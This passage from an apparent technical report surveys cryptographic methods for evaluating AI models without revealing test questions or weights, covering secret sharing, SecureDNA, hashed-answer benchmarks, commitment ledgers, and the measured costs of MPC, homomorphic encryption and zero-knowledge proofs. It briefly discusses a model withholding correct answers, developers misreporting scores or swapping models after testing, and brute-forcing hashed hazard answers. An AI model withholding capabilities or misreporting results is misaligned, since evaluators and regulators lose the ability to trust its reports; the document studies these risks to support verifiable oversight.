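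The most common method adds random noise whose average size is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one contributor can change the result. A developer's count can be anything from 0 to 33, so with ε = 1 the average error would be 33 on a total of 49, which makes the figure useless. For the number of models over the threshold, Δ is 1, so the average error would be 1 on an answer between 0 and 3, which is still too much. The same error would hardly matter in a count of how many of 5,000 red-teamers had found a working jailbreak. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to statistics about red-teamers or users than to comparisons between a few companies. Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi suggest it, along with minimum group sizes (k-anonymity), to reduce the risk that someone identifies people in pseudonymised data, but they acknowledge that both can make the data considerably less useful.

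### Parties that cheat

The developers' addition is secure only against semi-honest parties. C could wait until A and B had announced their subtotals of 31 and 65, work out the true total, and then announce 45 instead of 54. A and B would get a total of 40, and only C would know that the right answer was 49. A protocol with active security includes checks that catch this kind of cheating.

Such checks are easier to build when most of the parties are honest. In North's scheme, suppose custodian 3 reports 95 instead of 93. The three points no longer lie on a line, so the custodians can tell that a share is false but not which one, because each pair of shares now gives a different value (42, 41 or 38). If a fourth custodian held the share 9, they could identify the false share, because its point would be off the line through the other three.

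Honest-majority protocols use this redundancy. They assume that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, which keeps them relatively fast, and many can finish even if a corrupt party quits. Dishonest-majority protocols protect an honest party's input even when all the others are corrupt. They typically attach a secret check value to each number so that tampering can be detected. They are slower, and in general they can't stop a corrupt party from learning the result and quitting before the others get theirs.

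If North and South compute something on their own, a single cheater would be half of the parties, so they can't rely on an honest majority. They would need either the more resource-intensive kind of protocol or a third party. To use an honest-majority protocol, the three developers would have to assume that no two of them would ever collude against the third.

Active security also doesn't prevent false inputs. If C enters 0 for a model that has crossed the threshold, the protocol will correctly add the inputs it receives, but the total will be one too low. C could also enter 100, which equals −1 modulo 101 and cancels out a rival's 1. A zero-knowledge proof that every input is either 0 or 1 would rule out the 100 but not the false 0. The developers could agree to accept only scores signed by an institute, but they would then rely on the institute's test and on C having submitted the same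 model that it sells.

### The EDPB's conditions for split processing

The EDPB has had to decide when splitting personal data is good enough to protect it from foreign governments. In its example, a European organisation divides the data before sending it abroad, so that no processor's part is enough to reconstruct any of it. Each processor returns its result separately, and the organisation merges the results. The EDPB accepts this as an effective measure under the following conditions:

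1. Nobody can interpret a part, or attribute it to a particular person, without additional information.
2. Each part goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction.
3. If the processors work on the data jointly, for instance using MPC, none of them learns anything it did not already have.
4. The algorithm for the joint computation is secure against active adversaries.
5. The sender has analysed the data thoroughly and established that the authorities could not identify anyone by combining a part with other information they probably have, including the missing pieces.
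6. There is no evidence that the authorities in the different jurisdictions collaborate in a way that would give them all the parts, and neither country's authorities have the power to obtain the data in every jurisdiction.

The last condition is a collusion threshold for states, and no mathematical proof can show that an arrangement meets it. This is awkward for AI institutes because the countries most willing to compute something together are often allies whose intelligence services already cooperate. The UK and Australia, whose institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If they held two shares under a 2-of-3 rule, they could recover the secret together even if a neutral country held the third. A 3-of-3 rule would prevent this, but it would also give the neutral custodian a veto.

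Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi criticised the case as drafted in November 2020, pointing out that an organisation that already has all the data could do the processing itself. They thought the case makes sense only if every party contributes its own confidential data, a situation they considered extremely narrow. The final version still describes a single sender that splits its own data. The objection has less force for AI testing, because North and South are in that narrow situation, each with results it cannot show the other.

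They also noticed that the conditions require only that nobody can attribute a part to a person, and do not explicitly require encryption. A contractor might satisfy the first condition by storing red-teamers' names in one country and their transcripts in another, provided the transcripts gave no clue to who wrote them. Like pseudonymisation, this would not protect a set of virology questions.

### A working system: SecureDNA

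SecureDNA uses secret sharing to protect a list of biological hazards. Companies that make DNA to order use the system to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The orders may contain trade secrets, and the list has to stay secret too, because someone who knew which sequences and variants were on it could design an order to avoid them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compares orders with the list without revealing either.

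Ordinary hashing would not be enough, because the shortest DNA fragments that the system checks are only 30 letters long. With four possible letters, that leaves 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, fragments for an attacker to hash. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key, and divides the key among five servers in different regions using Shamir's scheme. Any three of them can process a request, and none ever sees the whole key. The 2024 preprint of the paper sets out the steps:

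1. The DNA company divides the order into short overlapping fragments and converts each one into an element *h* of a mathematical group. It hides *h* by raising it to a random power *r*, and sends *X* = *h*^*r* to three keyservers.
2. Each keyserver raises *X* to a power that it calculates from its share of the key *k*, and returns the result.
3. The company multiplies the three replies together, which gives *X*^*k*, and then removes *r* to get *h*^*k*.
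4. It sends *h*^*k* to a database that stores the hazard list in the same form, and the database reports whether there is a match.

The second and third steps are the same calculation that North's custodians used, but in the exponent. Suppose the key is 42 and two servers, with the shares 59 and 76, are enough to apply it. One returns *X*^(2 × 59) and the other returns *X*^(−76). Multiplying these gives *X*^42, without either server ever having the key.

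The protocol reveals nothing about the order to the keyservers. It reveals the order's length and which fragments match the list to the database, and may also reveal that two customers have ordered the same fragment. The company learns whether there is a match. This is another case of output leakage, because a company that could check unlimited fragments could gradually map the list. The keyservers therefore limit the number of requests. They also change the key every one to two weeks, so an attacker has to break into three keyservers between changes.

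The preprint assumed that all parties would follow the protocol. A single dishonest keyserver could have returned a wrong answer that kept a dangerous fragment from matching its entry on the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues describe the check that SecureDNA now uses against this in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*. The DNA company adds one extra request to each batch, chosen so that all the elements in the batch multiply to a value whose correct answer it already knows. If the servers' answers do not multiply to that known answer, at least one server has cheated. The random powers stop the servers from adjusting their replies to make errors cancel out. The check added less than 5% to the computing time in every test. It assumes that fewer than half of the keyservers are corrupt and that the company follows the protocol.

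Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the US, Europe and China had made. It would have refused 0.27% of them, including 30 false alarms. They estimate that the servers cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run and could screen more than all the DNA that companies currently make to order. As of April 2026 the software was still free to use, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

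The hazard list lacks the lasting protection of the key shares. Its hashes rely on a mathematical problem, related to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone who copied the database today, along with the keyed hash of one fragment they knew, could one day calculate the key and then test every possible fragment. Changing the key later would not protect the stolen copy. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) also found that the servers could not reliably verify which company they were dealing with, though they did not break the cryptography. This flaw weakened the limits on requests until version 1.1.0 fixed it.

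An AI institute could use the same design to look for contamination. Developer A would divide its training text into short passages and compare their keyed hashes with those of North's secret questions, while North, South and a third custodian each held a share of the key. A would not have to show anyone its training data, and North would not have to show A its questions. The check would find only exact matches, so it would miss paraphrased questions. A would also learn from each match that one of its passages was on the test, and could then delete the passage or train the model on the answer.

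## Publishing questions with hashed answers

SecureDNA needs keyservers in several regions and people to run them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a much simpler way to check information against a secret, similar to how websites check passwords. The makers of a test publish its questions in full, each with a hash of the right answer. A developer puts the questions to its own model, hashes the model's answers and looks for matches. The developer doesn't have to share its weights, and a hash only confirms an answer that the developer already has.

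Bricman wanted people to be able to measure what they or their models already know about a subject such as bioterrorism without learning more about it. An ordinary benchmark on that subject would publish questions with readable answers, which bioterrorists could use.

### The protocol

A hashmark, as Bricman calls such a test, takes several experts and an auditor to make:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
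2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and return their answers in hashed form.
3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading their answers, and anyone who broke into the auditor's office would find only hashes.

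Common hash functions such as SHA-256 are fast, which helps anyone trying many guesses. Bricman suggests argon2id, a deliberately slow function for storing passwords. It repeats its work many times and uses a lot of memory, so specialised chips gain less of an advantage. With 128 repetitions and 100 MiB of memory, Bricman puts the speed at about one hash a minute on one core of a consumer processor.

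The experts also add a salt, which is extra text hashed along with the answer. The salt here is the question itself, so an attacker trying a list of chemical names has to hash the list again for each question. Without the salt, the attacker could hash the list once and compare the results with the hashed answers to every question in every hashmark.

Everyone also has to write the answer in exactly the same way, because "Ethanol", "ethanol" and "ethyl alcohol" have unrelated hashes. Bricman gives no procedure for putting answers into a standard form, but asks for questions with one narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical or its SMILES string (a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text). SMILES strings need a further rule, because CCO and OCC are both valid for ethanol. For a hashmark to work, its publishers would have to set rules for capitals, spaces,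 units and spelling, and give developers the code that applies them. Otherwise, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Guessing the answers

The main threat to a hashmark is an attacker who hashes one guess after another until one matches. Suppose a question asks for a compound and the attacker has a list of a million plausible names. At one second per hash, trying every name takes about 11.6 days on one processor, or about 17 minutes on a thousand.

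Bricman's one-minute setting makes this 60 times slower, so a thousand processor cores would need almost 17 hours. That is still affordable. If a cloud company charged five cents an hour for each core, the attack would cost about $830. Many answers also have far fewer than a million candidates:

| Type of answer | Candidates | One second per hash, one processor | One minute per hash, one processor |
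|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | under 2 minutes | under 2 hours |
| A human protein-coding gene | about 20,000 | under 6 hours | 2 weeks |
| A compound from a long list | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |

Short factual answers are weak for this reason, and Bricman asks for answers that are obscure as well as unambiguous. It is hard to have both, because the easiest way to make an answer unambiguous is to take it from a standard catalogue, which an attacker can use as a list of guesses.

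Slowing the hash further also slows honest users. At one minute per hash, a developer with 500 questions already needs more than eight hours on one core. Doubling the time per hash doubles the work for both the developer and the attacker, and the attacker still needs only one hash per plausible guess.

Language models shorten the list of guesses an attacker has to check. A model that gets a question wrong on its first attempt may give the right answer somewhere in its first hundred, and checking a hundred guesses at a minute each takes one hour and 40 minutes. Bricman acknowledges that slow hashing and salting are the only defences against this. The paper argues that the protocol needs only to make the attack less attractive than other ways of finding the answer, and that a model that finds it in a hundred attempts already had some of the knowledge. The second argument isn't very reassuring,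 because someone with a hundred candidate methods might need months in a laboratory to find the one that works, but could find it in an afternoon by checking them against the hash. The problem also gets worse with time, because nobody can withdraw a published hash and each new generation of models is likely to guess better than the last.

Bricman considers having the protocol reveal only how many answers were right, and not which ones, but notes that an attacker could still test an answer by changing it and seeing whether the total went up or down.

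### What hashed answers cannot test

The developer runs the test and reports the score, so it could falsely report a high or low one. The model might also withhold correct answers. Bricman accepts both limits and recommends hashmarks only for people who really want to know what their own models can do. He is less worried about a third danger, that someone could use a hashmark to train a model in dangerous skills. Hashmarks provide a poor training signal because grading is slow and nearly correct answers get no credit. But this protection disappears once someone has cracked the hashes, because they can then grade answers at full speed.

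Open-ended tasks do not fit the format because correct answers can be worded differently. Two correct proofs of the same theorem, for example, will almost never match word for word. In *First Proof* (2026), Nelson, Spielman and colleagues set AI systems ten questions from their own mathematical research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time after publishing the questions. Encryption kept the answers from the models, but people still had to judge the attempts. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes a plan for mathematicians to referee AI systems' solutions to another ten questions in a blind review, with ratings from essentially flawless to rejected.

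Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem when an AI agent has to carry out a task, because a hash accepts only one design. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for agents, recommends checking the files an agent produces with a program, which can accept any design that works.

The questions themselves may be the most sensitive part. Bricman worries about drawing attention to a dangerous subject, and cites evidence that terrorists took up biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly said such weapons were simple to produce. Visibly hiding the answers could make people more curious. One remedy is to add decoy questions, but they make the score harder to interpret. If 50 of 500 questions are sensitive, a model that scores 90% may have missed all 50, and a model that scores 10% may have answered only those 50 correctly. Bricman considers both cases extremely unlikely.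 Another idea is to release the test in stages, so that the correct answers to one batch unlock the next. People who know little about the subject would then see only the early questions, but the early questions would get all the attention.

Recent biosecurity benchmarks restrict access to the questions too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. The most dangerous prompts that Marshall and colleagues wrote for BioTIER would be unsuitable for a hashmark, however slow the hash, because a hashmark makes its questions public.

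The closest successor to hashmarks, *P⁴Bench* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, avoids dangerous subjects. It publishes mathematical problems and keeps the answers private. A model's provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. *P⁴Bench* tests this on two kinds of problem whose solutions a computer can check directly, Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula) and discrete logarithms. Requiring a proof stops a provider from claiming a success it can't prove, but the provider can still hide a success by not submitting one, which is the more worrying deception in a test for dangerous capabilities. The method also wouldn't work for most virology questions, because no formula can confirm their answers.

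### Committing to a test or a result

An institute that publishes the hash of a test set or a result before revealing it is making what cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a message *m* and a random value, here called *r*, and returns

com = Commit(*m*; *r*)

A commitment scheme must be hiding, meaning the commitment *com* reveals nothing about the message *m*, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open the same *com* to two different messages. A common method is to hash *m* together with a random value *r*, publish the hash, and reveal *m* and *r* later so that anyone can recompute the hash.

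Commitments would have made it harder for C to cheat when the three developers added up their scores. If all three had to publish commitments to their subtotals before anyone opened one, C could still lie, but it would have to choose its false number before it knew the total. The commitments need the random value *r* because a subtotal can only be a whole number from 0 to 100, so A could identify it from a plain hash by trying all 101. If *r* is long and C keeps it secret until the opening, A can't test its guesses. A hashmark can't have a secret salt, because developers need the salt to check their own answers.

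Before testing A's model, North could commit to a file containing its questions, answers, grading code and danger threshold. If A later complained that North had moved the threshold after seeing the score, North could settle the dispute by opening the commitment to an auditor. But the commitment would not show that the questions were good or that the answers were right. It also would not show that North had used those questions in the test, although *TRUCE* (2024) proposes a zero-knowledge proof for that.

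Anything left out of the hash can still change. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics benchmark, publishes a SHA-256 commitment to 1,200 hidden test items. This commitment fixes the items' parameters, while separate hashes of the software fix their wording and the grader. The items are generated from a secret key, so if they leak, a new key produces a new set. *Know2Guess* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, hashed its test files, prompts, grader and analysis code before scoring, and then accepted a model's output only if its dataset hash matched the frozen one.

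Storing hashes in place of questions doesn't guarantee that the questions stay out of the records. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that did this with a restricted-access benchmark. Before publishing their data, the researchers scanned it for phrases from the questions and got 20,376 hits, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. The researchers decided to publish only derived figures openly and to release the raw transcripts on the same terms as the benchmark.

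### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

Anthropic has made the largest public use of hash commitments for dangerous-capability results. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, over 99% of them still unpatched. They could not publish the details without helping attackers, so they published hashes of some of the reports and promised to release those reports within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaws. They noted in a footnote that a hash doesn't prove anything about a file's contents, so the files could be empty.

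The company has since extended this to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a standard format, which hashmarks lack. Each finding is a document with sorted fields, no spaces between them and a fixed character encoding. It includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

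The ledger's dates are less reliable than its contents because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. To prove that an entry existed on a certain day, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months, and that the stated reveal dates did not match the days findings appeared.

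The owner of a commitment can also choose never to open it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed a 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, although Carlini and colleagues had allowed for another 45 days. Garrity later counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only a hash and a date, but the company never removes the hash, so people can count the withdrawals. Without a permanent record of this kind, an institute could commit to two contradictory results, "dangerous" and "safe", and later open whichever was convenient.

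### Opening a random sample

An outsider can learn something about the quality of a hidden test by inspecting part of it, provided that its owner doesn't choose which part. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a protocol for this called NoCherry. The owner commits to each question using a separate secret random value, and registers the list of commitments with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which produces a new one every three seconds, then determines which questions the owner must reveal. The servers record when the list arrived, so the owner can't backdate it unless all the servers that the auditor relies on collude.

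If 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and the owner has to reveal 100 at random, the chance of revealing at least one bad question is 65%. The chance is over 99% if 50 questions are bad, but only 10% if one is. An owner could cheat by registering five versions of the list, each with its own random draw, and showing only the best result. This raises the chance of hiding all 10 bad questions from 35% to 88%. NoCherry therefore allows one list per agreed name, and the auditor asks the servers directly which list the owner registered. Someone still has to stop the owner from registering under other names.

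The sample provides no evidence about questions that the owner left off the list. Each audit also reveals questions that were supposed to stay secret, which is a problem for hazardous material. If North revealed a random tenth of its biology questions every year, about 41% of them would be exposed after five years. North could show the sample only to South, but then everyone else would have to trust South's assessment of the questions' quality. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the software on local servers and plan to use it for a video benchmark shared by several institutions.

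## Testing a model under encryption alone: measured costs

A hash can fix North's questions in advance, but someone still has to run them on A's model. To keep both the questions and the weights secret, A and North can run the model with MPC. North could instead encrypt the questions homomorphically, which lets A run the model on them without decrypting them. Both methods work on ordinary machines and don't require either side to trust a chip maker. But both are slow, and they slow some steps of the model's arithmetic far more than others.

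### Inside one layer

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer consists of matrix products, which multiply the numbers by weights and add up the results. Between them come non-linear steps. The most troublesome is softmax, which turns a list of scores z₁ to zₙ into positive fractions that add up to 1:

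softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

These fractions set how strongly each earlier token affects the current one, a process known as attention.

With MPC, the costly part of a matrix product is the multiplication. Suppose one of A's weights is 6 and one of North's numbers is 7. A standard method uses two random masks, here *a* = 50 and *b* = 90, and their product *ab*. Before the test, A and North obtain shares of all three values, so that neither knows any of them. Then, working modulo 101 as before:

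1. They reveal the weight minus its mask, *d* = 6 − 50 = 57, and North's number minus its mask, *e* = 7 − 90 = 18. Both results look random.
2. Each party uses *d*, *e* and its own shares to calculate a share of *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*, which equals the product of the two secrets.
3. The four terms come to 56 + 80 + 92 + 16 = 244, which is 42 modulo 101, or 6 × 7.

The same method works on whole matrices. A and North can mask a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix once and reuse the masked copy, with a fresh mask for North's numbers each time. For each new token, each party then sends only 4,096 numbers, although the product takes 16.8 million multiplications. Softmax has no such shortcut because its exponentials and divisions are neither sums nor products. The parties have to approximate them with a series of multiplications and comparisons, and wait for each other's messages while doing so.

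*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how homomorphic encryption handles a layer. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so most matrix products multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. Attention also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. The encryption scheme can add and multiply but cannot calculate an exponential, so a polynomial has to approximate it. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to exp(x) when x is 1 (2.67 instead of 2.72) but far too low when x is 4 (23.7 instead of 54.6).

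A longer polynomial would be accurate over a wider range, but it would need more multiplications in a row. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of these before the server has to refresh it with bootstrapping, a slow operation that also adds some error. Fan and colleagues therefore try to keep the range narrow by using a version of the model that spreads unusually large values over many positions. They fit the polynomials to the range they expect, with a safety margin. They found similar ranges in two collections of general text, but a jailbreak made of strange symbols might well produce values outside them. The system checks for this, but North would still lose the result for that prompt.

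Softmax also takes the most time in some zero-knowledge proofs. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a model, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for 512 tokens on four models with between one and two billion parameters. The matrix products that use the models' weights took only about five seconds in total.

### What TRUCE measured

*TRUCE*, from Microsoft Research India, tested these ideas on real benchmarks in 2024. Its platform lets the owners of a model and a test choose among five arrangements:

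1. The test's owner trusts the developer and sends the questions through the developer's interface.
2. The weights are public, so the test's owner runs the model, and everyone else trusts the reported score.
3. Both sides trust a third party, which receives the weights and the questions and runs the test.
4. Both sides trust a confidential GPU, a graphics processor with an enclave mode.
5. Neither side shows its data to anyone. They run the model with MPC, and each assumes that the other follows the protocol.

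The researchers timed the last three on Azure cloud machines, each with an Nvidia H100 GPU. For MPC they used two machines connected at 24 gigabits per second. The table gives the time and MPC traffic for each test item.

| Model and test | Third party | Confidential GPU | MPC | MPC traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, sentiment of short texts | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, reasoning in Indian languages | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 15.1 GB |
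| Llama-2-7B, last word of a passage | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, image recognition | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 0.3 GB |

MPC was between 230 and 1,460 times slower than using a trusted third party, while the confidential GPU was 1% to 18% slower. On Llama-2-7B, the full test of 5,153 passages would take less than five minutes with a third party, but 17.6 hours with MPC, which would also move 199 terabytes between the two machines. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, sending the data for a single passage would take several minutes.

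The Llama test used samples of 100 tokens, but 0.053 seconds is too short for a model of this size to write 100 tokens one after another. The 12.3 seconds must therefore be the time for one pass through the model, which produces one token of output. A written answer needs a new pass for every token.

*TRUCE* describes the overhead of MPC as tractable, which is fair for one-word answers and a very fast connection. The system protects only against semi-honest parties, and A could still enter a weaker model's weights. Both sides must know the model's architecture, which A may also want to keep secret.

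### Proving a benchmark score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were concerned with developers that invent a score or swap models after the test. Their method uses zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check:

1. The developer converts its model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic conditions that all hold only if the calculation is correct. It also publishes a hash of the weights.
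2. It runs the model on a public test in the usual way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, it produces a proof that a model with the published hash gives that output for that input.
4. It bundles the proofs, or uses a further proof to show only the overall score.
5. If a customer later doubts an answer, the developer can prove that the model with the same hash gives that answer.

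The proofs hide the weights but reveal the general type of architecture. Bundled proofs also reveal every answer, which someone could use to train a copy of the model, whereas a single proof of the score keeps the answers private. The developer can share the model's answers immediately and produce the proofs later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Proving key |
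|---|---|---|---|
| Small multi-layer network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a miniature transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. The miniature transformer has a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but does four times as many operations, which accounts for part of the twentyfold difference in time. Each proof covers one token, so proving a single token took 46 minutes, even though the transformer is tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-2-7B. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

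This method does not give North mutual secrecy, because the developer has to read the questions to run the model on them. South and colleagues suggest a private benchmark identified by its hash, but that would not change this. They acknowledge that a developer could also train a model on the public test, then produce a valid proof of its inflated score. North needs to keep its questions from a curious developer, which MPC as *TRUCE* used it can do, and to guard against a developer that swaps models, which a zero-knowledge proof can do.

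### The best figures from 2025 and 2026

Proofs have become much faster since then. *DiFR* (2025) lists earlier results for language models, including 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B with one system and 803 seconds per pass for Llama-2-13B with another, zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. In November 2026, two new systems reduced the time further and worked on larger models.

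Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that it produced a given response. The company tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100, at 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

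FlashProve hides the weights, but the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about them. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context and does not cover random sampling, which chatbots normally use to generate text.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covered sampling and longer texts. The system took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, which cost 6.4 cents. These proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. That rules out long-term use with a secret model but is not a problem for an open one. Solberg also notes that a FlashProve proof covers only one output token by default, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

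Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the software and batch size. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If A sold the original model, a proof about the whole-number version would not show that North had tested the product. For the proof to apply to the product, A would have to sell the whole-number version.

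Homomorphic encryption has also improved. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a time of about ten minutes for one 128-token input to BERT-base (roughly 110 million parameters). Fan and colleagues ran an input of the same length through Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds on one H100. But they assume the weights are public, and the user has to look up each token's list of numbers before encrypting it. A would therefore have to give North the part of the model that contains those lists. *TurboFHE* (2026) divides the work among several GPUs, but still describes homomorphic inference as needing a lot of computation and memory.

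MPC has made less progress on large models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, at about five minutes per token, and most evaluations still use models no larger than BERT. *FuseFSS* (2026) processes a 128-token input to BERT-large in 3.0 seconds, down from 4.0 with Sigma, the system behind *TRUCE*'s MPC figures. FuseFSS also requires the parties to prepare 37 GB of keys in advance for each run. None of these results improves on *TRUCE*'s 12.3 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

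| System | Method | Parameters | Time | Network or data sent | Adversary assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRUCE* | MPC | 7 billion | 12.3 s per token | 38.6 GB per token at 24 gigabits a second | One semi-honest partner |
| PUMA, in *From Models to Services* | MPC | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token | Messages among three parties throughout | Semi-honest parties |
| *FuseFSS* | MPC | About 340 million | 3.0 s per 128-token input | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys | Two servers that do not collude |
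| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 366 s per 128-token input | One encrypted message each way | A semi-honest server |
| FlashProve, in Help Net Security | Zero-knowledge proof | 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | A 19 MB proof | A cheating developer |
| Solberg | Proof that is not zero-knowledge | 32 billion | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | A 141 MB proof | A cheating developer |

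The proof systems are so much faster partly because the developer runs the model on readable questions, and only the proof needs cryptography.

### How long 1,000 questions would take

Suppose North has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and A's model has 7 billion parameters. If each answer is one token, the test takes 3.4 hours at *TRUCE*'s figure of 12.3 seconds per token, with 38.6 terabytes of traffic. If each answer is 200 tokens long and every token takes the same time, the test takes 28 days. Using more machines could shorten this, as could reusing work from earlier tokens, which *Cachemir* (2026) does for homomorphic encryption.

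A leading developer's model is probably much larger. If running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 400-billion-parameter model would take about eight days for the multiple-choice test and more than four years for the written answers. Models like Llama 4 Maverick reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but which weights they use depends on the question. With MPC, A and North would have to hide which weights are used or run the whole model every time.

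MPC may be most practical today for testing a developer's safeguards. Developers often use small classifiers to screen prompts for dangerous requests. If A's classifier were the size of BERT-Base, North could try 1,821 secret jailbreaks on it in about 40 minutes without showing A any of them. Multiple-choice tests are also feasible on models with up to about 8 billion parameters, but such models are rarely the ones whose dangerous capabilities worry governments most.

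Proofs are practical on larger models if A may see the questions. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* considers it technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running, so North could check that A sells the model it tested. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that enclaves were the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. The newer proofs weaken that conclusion for detecting a swapped model, but it still holds for long answers to secret questions.

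The hardest tests to run under encryption are agent tasks, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps by running commands, reading files or searching the web. At *TRUCE*'s rate, an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens would need 14 days per task. The actual time would be longer, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In Solberg's longest test, with 16,384 tokens, attention already made up about half of the work.

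The tools cause a separate problem, because ordinary software can't run an encrypted command. North would have to decrypt each command, run it on its own machine and encrypt the result before the model could continue. If the agent searched the web, the search company would see the query, which might give away the question.

A proof of the final score would also have to cover the tools. South and colleagues encountered a simple form of this problem with HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs. To prove that a program works without revealing it, a developer would have to prove every token in order, then prove that the program ran correctly. For a simulated cyberattack, the proof would also have to cover every computer the agent interacted with.

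## Hardware enclaves: how they work and what a prototype measured

Inside an enclave, the model runs on readable questions with readable weights, so none of its arithmetic needs masks or approximations. A and North could both send their secrets to the enclave, which would run the test and return only the score. This makes the test faster, but they would have to trust the company that made the chip.

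### From the chip up

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP make an enclave out of a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. As Trask and colleagues explain, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Graphics processors work similarly, and NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100.

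A different key encrypts the enclave's memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip creates this key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave uses keys that exist only in the protected memory to encrypt anything it writes to disk.

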